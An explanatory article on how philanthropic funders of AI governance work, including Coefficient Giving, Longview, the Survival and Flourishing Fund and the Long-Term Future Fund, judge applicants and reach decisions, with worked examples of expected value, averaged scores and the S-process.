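# How philanthropic funders evaluate the impact of AI governance grantees

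## Who funds AI governance work, and why is its impact hard to judge?

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Independent work on it includes think-tank research, draft legislation, briefings for lawmakers and training for people who want to enter the field. A few philanthropic funders pay for most of this work. They influence which organisations start, grow or close, but they get little of the kind of feedback that a business gets from sales or a hospital gets from patient records.

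### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. It directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over $200 million of it from other donors, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million that year, according to a job advertisement titled *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). The team pays for policy research and advocacy in the United States and abroad, for field-building (bringing people and institutions into a young subject), and for technical governance, such as tests of what AI models can do and ways to verify that parties are keeping an agreement.

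Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but also runs its own funds. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 digest, it directed over $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The second figure is a rough estimate, made by doubling half a year's growth in the running total on Longview's website. US AI policy is one of its main priorities, and Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* also mentions talent pipelines into government and US–China discussions on AI and arms control. One of its funds, described in Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview offers its report on those grants to people thinking of giving more than $100,000.

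The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Tallinn is unusually specific about the governance measures he wants, including data-centre certification, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists the Institute for Law and AI among past grantees. For 2026, Macroscopic planned up to $100 million in combined grants and investments across AI governance, the welfare of AI systems, animal welfare and other causes, according to its job advertisement *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*.

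The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller and used public donations and larger gifts to make grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, according to EA Funds, its parent organisation. The bulletin's best guess for its recent payouts is $3 million a year. In August 2026 its managers announced that it would close. One change they described in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* was that other funders now run large programmes in areas where the LTFF was once one of few funders. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will support technical safety and AI governance.

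The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, an average of under €3 million a year, to public interest groups in 27 countries. Its money comes from about 20 partner funders, 18 of which have pledged €10 million, according to European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. In 2026, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, announced $8 million for 12 organisations and a further $10 million for an open call, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Most of the first grants were for $500,000, to groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which work on labour, civil rights and corporate accountability.

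The coalitions focus mostly on harms that AI already causes or could soon cause, while Coefficient, Longview, Tallinn and the LTFF have concentrated on catastrophes. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Coefficient's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that they are typically sceptical of regulation that does little about worst-case risks, and often find rules against smaller harms too restrictive. So a European Fund grantee could win a law that its own funder considers a success and Coefficient considers worthless or slightly bad.

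These sums are hard to compare. Coefficient's $140 million is for governance alone, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $29 million also includes technical research, and Longview's total seems to include its work on nuclear weapons. They may also soon be out of date. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Staff are already scarcer than money. Grantmakers on Coefficient's catastrophic-risk teams each handle more than $10 million a year on average, which limits how closely they can follow any one grantee.

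### The life of a grant

A grant begins when an organization applies or the funder's own staff approach it. A grant investigator, the staff member who argues for or against the proposal, assesses whether to fund it and how much to give. Someone with authority over the money then approves or declines it. The grantee receives either general support, which it can spend as it chooses, or money for a named project. During the work, the funder may check on progress through a call or short form, and towards the end it conducts a renewal review to decide whether to continue the funding. The early steps can be quick. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis told applicants to expect a form that takes under an hour and a final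 decision within eight weeks, for grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million.

### What Open Philanthropy was trying to buy

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's governance team, gave the fullest early account of the aims behind such grants in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). The ultimate aim was to raise the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Grantees can only pursue intermediate goals, such as a new regulation, and Muehlhauser found it difficult to know which ones would help.

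That difficulty shaped what Open Philanthropy funded. It funded research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, for instance at GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. It also funded research and advocacy for the few goals that already looked good, such as better methods for gaining confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. It paid for scholarships and careers advice, on the theory that capable people would be useful whichever goals turned out to be right. It also funded training and advice for governments and companies, through organizations such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

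Muehlhauser had no concrete list of approved goals at the time, because views inside Open Philanthropy were still changing. Without such a list, a funder cannot judge grantees by checking which policies they have won. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen could name measures they valued, including California's SB 53, a law that places safety requirements on large AI developers. They still saw substantial uncertainty about how different policies would affect the risks, and they continued to fund experts who disagreed with one another. Two groups they supported had produced papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons. Funding both sides of a question that even a well-informed funder cannot yet settle is a reasonable way to learn, but it makes it harder to define success for either grantee.

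### Why the results are hard to see

The funders concerned with catastrophe want to prevent a future event, and success would mean that it never happens, so they have to judge grants by more immediate results. One example in Berger's letter is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 to its forerunner in 2019, when it was a student side project. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS has clearly succeeded at placing people in jobs, but the employment figures don't show whether those jobs have made a catastrophe less likely.

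Tracing a policy outcome back to a grant is difficult, even when everyone agrees that the outcome was good. Muehlhauser's 2020 account opens with a case from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. Their law paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

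The two foundations share the credit for the bill with a team of scholars, two senators, their aides and the colleagues who voted for it, and there is no agreed way to divide it. According to Carter's later account, written with William Perry and quoted in one of Muehlhauser's footnotes, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft the bill.

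The footnote also raises the question of *counterfactual impact*, meaning the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the senators would have passed much the same law a month later, the grant only sped things up by a month. If the scheme would have died in committee without Carter's report, most of the programme can be credited to the grant. The grant would be worth far more in the second case, but Nunn's and Carter's recollections are consistent with both. This case is famous and well documented, and the evidence will usually be thinner for a think tank whose paper was one of several on a legislator's desk last year.

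AI funders also share credit with each other. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $15 million for Longview's operating costs (*Longview Philanthropy General Support*, 2024). EA Funds reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy's offer to match $3.5 million in donations to the LTFF had been filled. If a Longview grantee does well, Longview and Coefficient can both fairly count it, so adding up the funders' successes would count it twice. These ties also make support from several funders a weaker sign of an organisation's quality. Two funders may agree because each looked hard, or because they share money, contacts and people. In 2023 the LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, an overlap that EA Funds said both organisations were trying to reduce.

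### When a success may do harm

A funder who solved all of these problems might still not know whether a grant did good. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by shifting development to states with lower safety standards. He called this *sign uncertainty*, meaning that the funder is unsure whether achieving the goal would help or hurt. He had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as grants to engineers for technical safety work.

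He illustrated the resulting loss with an example of two $1 million grants, whose results are measured in arbitrary units of social benefit.

| | Grant that cannot do harm | Grant that might do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of +100 units | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of −100 units | 0% | 20% |
| Expected value | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per expected unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

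A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For the harmless grant, that is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, so a $1 million grant costs $25,000 per unit. For the risky one, it is (0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. Both grants have a 40% chance of a large success, but the risky grant's 20% chance of a large harm halves its expected value and doubles the cost per unit. The cost per unit rises faster as the chance of harm increases further. At 30%, the risky grant would be worth 10 units at $100,000 each, and at 40% its expected value would be zero.

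This affects decisions because a grant's expected value must reach the funder's *funding bar*, which moves with the money available. At a bar of $30,000 a unit, for example, the first grant passes and the second fails. Open Philanthropy had traditionally used a bar for benefit per dollar, but in 2020 it was still working out which bar to apply to grants aimed at the long-run future. Muehlhauser concluded that sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a goal would do more good than harm, often pulled the goal below the bar.

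If the harm in the example comes from a policy that passes and then backfires, the harmless grant leads to a new policy 40% of the time and the risky grant 60% of the time. A reviewer who later counted policies passed would rank the risky grant higher, although it is worth half as much.

### Hits-based giving

Muehlhauser tied the governance programme to *hits-based giving*, the practice of funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the whole. The harmless grant in the table is a mild case. It has a 60% chance of achieving nothing, and a funder should still make it if 40 expected units clear the bar. When it does achieve nothing, the funder has seen the result that it thought most likely. (The approach is much less forgiving of grants that do damage, since the hits then have to pay for the harm as well.)

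One failed grant is weak evidence about a funder's skill. Suppose 10% of a skilled funder's grants turn into hits, compared with 5% of a poor funder's. Any one grant then has a 90% chance of failing with the skilled funder and a 95% chance with the poor one. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence, since their probability is about 35% for the skilled funder and 60% for the poor one. Thirty straight failures are about five times as likely with the poor funder, whereas a single hit is twice as likely with the skilled one.

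A fair test therefore needs the whole portfolio, including the grants that went nowhere. Berger's letter names several early bets that paid off, including MATS, but doesn't compare them with the early bets that didn't. It is good evidence that hits occur, but it gives little indication of how often. The arithmetic also assumes that an observer can recognise a hit, and in AI governance people often disagree about whether a grant was one. A funder with bad judgment could explain away a long run of failures in the same terms as a funder with good judgment, at least for a while. Until enough results come in, an outsider learns more from how the funder made its decisions: what it asked, what it predicted, and whether a project failed for reasons that were visible at the start.

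## What evidence do funders ask applicants for?

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance set out what the funder wanted from applicants. It invited work on policy proposals, law, international agreements, the practices of leading AI companies, technical tools for governance, and the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The call closed on 25 January 2026, when the team moved staff time towards finding gaps in the field. Anyone could apply, including individuals, but Coefficient told organisations it had already funded to contact their last grant investigator, who might send them to the form. The published criteria are therefore a better guide to what new applicants had to show than to what previous grantees had to show.

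### Two stages and six criteria

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, on which Coefficient suggested spending no more than an hour. It aimed to reply within three weeks, usually without feedback. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient expected to take two to six hours. It then aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to open a grant investigation, during which the applicant could still revise the plan and settle the budget. An applicant who already had a plan could therefore reach the investigation stage for a grant of a few million dollars after three to seven hours of writing. The organisation also kept the first stage short in its 2025 call for technical work, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, where applicants started with 300 words.

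Coefficient used the expression of interest mainly to assess three of the six criteria: *theory of change*, *track record* and *strategic judgment*. The theory of change is the chain of steps by which the applicant expects the project to reduce catastrophic risk. Coefficient asked whether this strategy was plausible and whether it justified the planned activities. Track record included similar projects the applicant had managed well, but new teams could point to other signs of promise. Strategic judgment meant making sound decisions under uncertainty or time pressure. Coefficient looked for people who were open about how they reached their conclusions and who took the size of a problem into account.

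In the full proposal, staff examined all three more thoroughly and also assessed the remaining criteria. Under *project risks*, applicants had to identify the main ways the project could fail or do harm, and Coefficient wanted them to focus on the likely and serious ones rather than list everything. *Cost-effectiveness* meant that the budget was reasonable for the project's goals, counting any time the project would take from outsiders. *Scale* concerned the size of the grant.

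Uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm can put it below the funding bar, yet Open Philanthropy asked applicants about harm mainly at the second stage. A knowledgeable reader might spot the danger in the theory of change at the first stage, but would have to do so without the applicant's help. The first stage also came to matter more. By October 2024 applications had overwhelmed the staff, and Open Philanthropy warned that it would now reject some applicants whom it would previously have invited to continue.

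Coefficient was more specific about the evidence it wanted for research projects. It hoped to see an open question, a realistic scope and often a specific audience. It preferred experienced researchers at an established institution, or working closely with one, though a well-defined plan and named expert advisers could make up for limited experience. It also suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. That is a good way to screen out questions with no practical use, but it can't show that anyone in government will read the findings.

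### General support and the first grant

Requests for general support have to meet a higher standard than requests for project grants because, as Coefficient Giving explains, they are broader and more complex to assess. An investigator can examine a project's plan, but general support may pay for work the organisation hasn't thought of yet. The investigator therefore has to judge the organisation itself, and the best evidence is usually its past work. For this reason, Coefficient expects an applicant's plans to stay close to its past successes. A group known for legal research that wants to run a public campaign should ask for a project grant, since its papers are weak evidence that it can campaign. Applicants for general support should also show sound financial management, such as up-to-date records, sensible reserves and a history of finishing projects on time and within budget.

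Open Philanthropy's older staff guidance was much more favourable to unrestricted funding. Levine wrote in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (2019) that many of its favourite grants gave an excellent person unrestricted support, because grantees tend to know their work better than the funder does. The two positions are compatible if staff give that freedom to people they have come to trust and ask applicants they don't know for a plan. Levine also wrote that a project grant gives the funder less control if a well-funded organisation would have done the project anyway, because the grant frees the organisation's other money for something else. Investigators therefore asked why the applicant couldn't pay for the project with its existing money.

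Restricted grants also have drawbacks for grantees. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026), unrestricted grants let groups adjust their strategy to geopolitical shifts, and many of its grantees' court victories in 2025 took years of continuous work. A project grant lets the funder test one plan more clearly, but it can tie the grantee to that plan after circumstances change.

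When Coefficient funds an organisation for the first time, it usually prefers to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It considers renewing the grant, possibly at a larger scale, once it has more evidence of success. The first grant is partly a way to learn about the grantee, and the upper figure limits how much Coefficient would lose on a mistake. Coefficient doesn't explain the lower figure, but limited staff time is a likely reason. A grantmaker responsible for $10 million a year would need to make 50 grants of $200,000 to spend it, or five of $2 million. In 2019 Levine similarly suggested replacing several small grants with one large grant to an organisation that could pass the money on. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier version of the call, listed the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview among other possible funders for smaller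 projects.

One or two years is a short time in which to judge policy work. Levine thought two or three years of funding would often be enough for a small organisation to plan, and Open Philanthropy gave the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology five years of funding because it would need time to build expertise. A think tank on a first grant from Coefficient may well have papers and meetings to show, but no law, when the grant comes up for renewal.

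### What investigators ask themselves

Longview Philanthropy starts from a longlist of projects suggested by its researchers and its network of experts. Longview's *Grantmaking* gives two lists of questions that staff then try to answer. Early in an investigation, they ask what the grant's biggest effects will be, which premises the case for it depends on, and what would happen if Longview did not recommend the money. They look at the grantee's strengths and weaknesses and the competence of the key people. They also consider cost-effectiveness, the track record of this kind of work, why the grant might fail, and what harm it could do.

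Staff use the second list to reach a decision. They ask what new information has come up and which questions remain open, settle the final budget, and write down concrete predictions about the grant's effects.

Two of Longview's questions, on the counterfactual and on the track record of the *kind of work*, have no direct equivalent among Coefficient's six criteria. Open Philanthropy's investigators did consider the counterfactual, since Levine's list includes who else could fund a project and why they weren't doing so, but an applicant who read only the six criteria might not think to offer evidence on it. The track record of the kind of work is distinct from the applicant's own. For example, a think tank may have an excellent record of publishing reports even if such reports rarely change a law.

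The predictions come from Longview's staff, and Levine likewise encouraged Open Philanthropy's investigators to make numerical forecasts that someone could check later. The investigators also had to present the best argument that the grant would achieve nothing. Some added a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness, which for work on the long-run future meant estimating how much the grant might reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Applicants may not have to supply such figures. In a newer Coefficient call, on how AI could affect health and prosperity, programme officer Deena Mousa told applicants they weren't expected to quantify their impact. That seems sensible, because applicants have an incentive to choose generous numbers.

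### How other application forms differ

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks more about money. It now uses one rolling application for both its main funding round and its "speculation grants", faster grants chosen by about 40 people with their own budgets. Applicants in a hurry have to provide "more information, not less", according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

*SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a previous form that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has left online, required applicants to describe their plan for impact in one to three sentences and attach a longer document on their history and how their plans related to the fund's mission. They also supplied a one-page budget, an anonymised list of staff pay and a rough figure for the money they already had. They explained how their plans would change if they received, for example, half of what they requested, and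 stated how confident they were of spending the money as planned, preferably in percentages. Those percentages are easy to check later, but they concern the grantee's spending rather than its results.

Applicants also had to say which funders had turned them down and guess why. The question is reasonable because another funder may well have noticed a real problem, but it can also lead one funder to repeat another's mistake. Coefficient gave little feedback on expressions of interest, so other funders might struggle to tell whether it had rejected an applicant on merit or because its staff lacked time.

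The previous form also let applicants include up to three links that the fund's advisers would find "legibly impressive". Such links matter when readers are busy, and in the 2026 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund required its reviewers only to skim each eligible application. Applicants can link to a well-received report much more easily than to a private briefing that changed an official's mind.

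| | Coefficient Giving's criteria | Longview Philanthropy's questions | Survival and Flourishing Fund's previous short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | A plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk | The biggest effects and the premises behind them | A plan in one to three sentences |
| Outputs | For research, clear questions and often a specific audience | Concrete predictions, made by staff | Up to three optional links to impressive material |
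| Budget | Reasonable for the goals, including costs to others | Final figure settled late in the investigation | One page, plus staff pay and the effect of a smaller grant |
| Other funding | Not among the six criteria | What would happen without the grant | Money in hand, other applications and past rejections |

None of the three asks applicants for referees, but funders do seek outside opinions. Coefficient reserved the right to show applications to outside advisers, and Levine described asking other funders and people in the field what they thought of a possible grant. These opinions are probably more candid than a letter from a referee the applicant picked, but the applicant has no chance to correct them. Applicants have to describe policy influence under "track record" or its equivalent, and because none of the three specifies what would count as evidence of it, they must work out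 for themselves what will persuade the funder.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes the LTFF's successor, which is always open to applications and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, so it mostly serves projects below Coefficient's usual minimum. The fund backs new projects and tolerates failure, which suits applicants with little track record. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* says the application form takes less than an hour. According to Grantable's *EA Funds*, a listing for grant-seekers, the LTFF's old form had a section called "Alternatives to funding" and let applicants choose whether the fund would publish a report on their grant.

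The European AI & Society Fund is outside effective altruism, the movement most of these funders grew out of, and it draws different applicants. It received 325 proposals for its 2025 grants on holding people accountable for harmful uses of AI, and funded 15, just under 5%. About three quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations whose main work is not technology. The fund says it chose groups with diverse and complementary approaches, so a proposal's chances presumably depended in part on the other proposals. Levine, by contrast, was wary of strategies that need grantees to fit together closely, and preferred to assess each grant on its own terms. A migrants' rights group that challenges automated profiling could be a strong candidate for the European fund but have no evidence to offer on Coefficient's first criterion, which concerns catastrophic risk.

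### What one think tank could show

Suppose a think tank in Washington asks Coefficient for $500,000 a year for two years. It wants to draft a federal rule that would make AI companies report serious incidents, and to brief the officials who could adopt it.

A think tank proposing an incident-reporting rule for AI companies might have a theory of change with five steps: it writes a workable draft, officials take it up, the rule comes into force, companies report honestly, and regulators use the reports to prevent a catastrophe. Notes from meetings with interested officials could support the early steps, and the history of incident reporting in aviation could support the later ones. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, each looks plausible, but the chance of completing all five is about 17% (0.7⁵). The evidence is also weakest for the last step, which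 produces the benefit.

To show its track record, a think tank could submit an earlier report, a bill that borrowed two paragraphs from it, and an email from the congressional aide who borrowed them. Evidence of policy influence is rarely much stronger. It would show that the aide used the text, but not that the bill would have been worse without it. The think tank also chose the example, so if only one of its 20 reports reached a bill, a reviewer who sees just that one will overestimate the influence of the other 19.

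Strategic judgment is hard to document. A think tank could send a memo explaining what it had expected from a project and why it abandoned it. A good memo shows that the staff can explain a decision, but not necessarily that they make good ones, and it may partly reflect how well they know the funder. Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with the views behind its AI grants would probably improve their odds, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

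Under project risks, the think tank might warn that companies could investigate fewer incidents so they have fewer to report, and promise to withdraw its support if that looked likely. This would show that it had thought about the danger, but not that it would abandon two years of work with salaries at stake.

The budget could list two researchers, a lawyer and some events, all at normal rates. That might be enough to meet the cost-effectiveness criterion as Coefficient words it, even if the applicant never estimates what the rule would be worth. The request is also a usual size for a first grant, but the funder still wouldn't know whether half the money would achieve nearly as much, or twice the money far more. Levine reported that asking applicants what they would do with double the amount often led to a much better grant.

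All of this could be accurate and the grant could still change very little. Suppose the think tank already has $1 million a year from other donors, and the reporting rule is its top priority. Without Coefficient's grant, it would pay for its work on the rule out of that million and cancel a $500,000 series of conferences. The grant would in effect pay for the conferences, even though the proposal is about the rule. A second budget, showing what the think tank would do without the grant, could reveal this. But the think tank would write that budget too, and it would have good reason to list the rule among the work it would cancel.

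## How do funders turn that evidence into a decision?

Whether the think tank's proposal gets funded depends partly on how the funder combines the opinions of several readers, who may disagree. One might love it, while another thinks it reasonable and a third expects it to achieve nothing. At Coefficient Giving, one investigator has to persuade senior colleagues. Longview needs two enthusiasts on its staff, while the LTFF averaged its managers' scores. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiast with enough money to allocate can be enough.

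### Coefficient Giving: a case in writing

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, ending with follow-up after payment. The process usually starts when an investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a few reviewers, including a manager or another senior colleague. The note explains how interested the investigator is and which questions need answers. Coefficient calls this stage "strong interest", and it is meant to avoid asking a grantee for detailed information when the grant is unlikely to be approved.

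If senior staff agree, the investigation begins. It typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, although complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. If the investigator still favours the grant, they expand the note into a fuller case and submit it to their manager and senior leadership for "conditional approval". They discuss it and often decide within a week or two, usually without further input from the grantee. Sometimes the discussion changes the proposal, for instance by narrowing the project or adding money for a new employee.

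Coefficient then recommends the grant for formal approval to the body that will pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and most of the exceptions were cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request, so the decision is effectively made before this stage. The 99.5% covers only proposals that an investigator and the leadership already supported. It doesn't show how many proposals fail before that point, or how often leaders turn down a grant that an investigator wants to make.

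Coefficient's funds vary in how they apply these stages. They may skip the strong-interest note for proposals from open calls and for renewals that aren't much larger than the previous grant. Some senior staff have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which they can recommend without the standard approval.

The arrangement goes back to the organisation's early years, when Open Philanthropy set out to hire people who knew a field well and then rely heavily on their judgment. Every grant needed the agreement of Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director, but they hoped eventually to do little more than spot-check a claim or two. By March 2017 they had turned this into a "50/40/10 rule". For a programme officer with $10 million to give, it would have worked like this:

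- Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least $5 million of the grants.
- Up to $4 million could go to grants they weren't persuaded by, but could easily imagine supporting if they knew more.
- Up to $1 million could go to grants that met neither test, subject to basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy argued for having so few decision-makers because a larger group would struggle to understand grants that depend on a lot of specialist context. That is plausible for AI governance, where the case for a grant may depend on which committee will write a bill and who on its staff could be persuaded. The drawback is that the approvers know the grant mainly through the investigator arguing for it. If the investigator has overrated a think tank's contacts in Congress, an approver could easily miss the mistake even after reading the write-up carefully.

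### Longview: two people who find it exceptional

Longview Philanthropy recommends a grant if at least two members of its team consider it exceptional at the end of the investigation. This rule lets Longview back a project that most of its staff find unconvincing, which suits a funder looking for a few large successes. Requiring two people also gives some protection against one person's unusual judgment.

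That protection gets weaker as more people review each grant. Suppose each staff member has a 10% chance of mistaking an ordinary grant for an exceptional one, independently of the others. The chance that at least two reviewers make this mistake is 1% with two reviewers and about 26% with ten. Assuming independence is also generous, because colleagues who have read the same investigation will tend to make the same mistakes. I expect a second opinion to add most when it comes from someone who did some of their own research.

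Longview's staff then write a report for the philanthropists they advise, who decide whether to give. The report contains the case for the grant, numerical predictions, a plan for following the grant's progress, and the strongest case against the grant, with the reasons for recommending it anyway. These objections come from an organisation that has already decided to recommend the grant, so a sceptical donor might still want to speak to someone who would have opposed it.

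### The Long-Term Future Fund: an average score

The LTFF gave each application to a principal investigator, one of its fund managers, who weighed the benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years and was 2.9 in 2023.

Suppose three managers give the think tank 4, 3 and 1.5. The average is 8.5 ÷ 3 = 2.83, so the same scores pass a threshold of 2.5 and fail one of 2.9. Because the extra scores were optional, the result could also depend on who had time to vote. Without the third manager's score, the average would be 3.5, above both thresholds. If the third manager instead thought the rule would backfire and gave −4, the average would drop to 1. One strong opponent could therefore block a grant that two colleagues liked,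 which makes sense for a funder worried about doing harm but makes unconventional projects harder to fund.

The LTFF has closed, and EA Funds announced no scoring rule when it launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers planned to continue part-time, has the closest surviving version of the LTFF's method. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale and averaging, with a threshold "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". The think tank's score of 2.83 would pass or fail depending on where in that range the fund set its threshold.

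A score of this kind records a judgment but not the reasons for it, so the fund's decisions depended heavily on who the managers were. The LTFF mostly chose managers who spent most of their time on the kinds of work it funded, such as research, AI policy or running organisations. *Closing the LTFF*, written by one of the fund's managers, attributes its track record mainly to those managers' judgment and gives this as the main reason for not passing the name to a new team.

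The same manager said that some of the most exciting grants, including work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, were legally complex or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The manager had gradually begun to consider proposals with those constraints in mind, which an average score would not show. Some governance proposals may therefore have started at a disadvantage unrelated to their expected impact.

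### The Survival and Flourishing Fund: the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the *S-process*, short for "simulation process". Instead of voting on whether to fund applicants, each evaluator, known as a recommender, states how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, given how much that applicant has already received. These "marginal value functions" normally slope downwards, because an organisation's first $100,000 tends to pay for more important things than its fifth. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns allocating money, each time to the applicant for which that recommender most values the next dollar (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

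In a small example, two recommenders, A and B, each allocate $200,000 in steps of $100,000. The numbers show how much each recommender values the first and second $100,000 given to each of three policy groups.

| | A: first $100,000 | A: second $100,000 | B: first $100,000 | B: second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Law centre | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Advocacy group | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

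1. A gives $100,000 to the think tank, which A values at 10.
2. B gives $100,000 to the advocacy group, valued at 9.
3. A now values the think tank's next $100,000 at only 6, so A picks the law centre at 7.
4. B still values more money for the advocacy group at 8, and gives it another $100,000.

The S-process favors groups with one strong supporter, so the advocacy group ends up with $200,000, twice as much as either of the others, even though A considers it worthless. Averaging the two recommenders' numbers would favor groups that everybody finds acceptable, and the same $400,000 would be split into $200,000 for the think tank and $100,000 for each of the other two.

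The funder decides how much each recommender gets to allocate. If Jaan Tallinn trusted A more and split the money $300,000 to $100,000, A would have two more turns' worth of influence than B, and the result would be the same as under averaging. In the real process, Tallinn states how much he values deferring to each recommender, again with diminishing returns, and can make final adjustments to the grants.

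The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six on a main track and three each on freedom and fairness tracks. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks down where each organisation's money came from, and includes a simulated thirteenth recommender, the "synthetic mean", whose values are the average of everyone else's. Five policy organisations show how much these funding sources differed.

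| | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 | $572,000 |
| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 | $516,000 |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

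A zero in this table isn't necessarily a rejection. Once one recommender has paid for what an organisation needs most, the others may reasonably spend their money elsewhere, so the main track's recommenders could have thought well of GovAI and still given it nothing. But three people on the freedom track supplied 94% of the recommendation for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and 98% of Encode's, and either group might have received much less from a different three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that recommenders change from round to round and may see the same application differently.

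The freedom and fairness tracks each had an advance estimate of $2–4 million, but the freedom track recommended $13.99 million in total and the fairness track $1.8 million. Part of the money is in matching pledges, which grantees receive only if they raise money elsewhere. GovAI's total includes $696,000 in such pledges. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted them, because it counted the outside donations as part of what the grant would achieve.

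The S-process is now spreading beyond Tallinn. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager, opened a version of it to any sizeable donor, and up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money will go mostly through its first round. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, explains how funders share costs. If one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the other $50,000. Habryka suggests that donors set aside about 10 hours if they are deciding which evaluators to trust, or 50 if they are assessing applicants themselves. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a financial reason to win donors' trust and some reason to prefer spending now to waiting.

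### How recommenders judged policy groups

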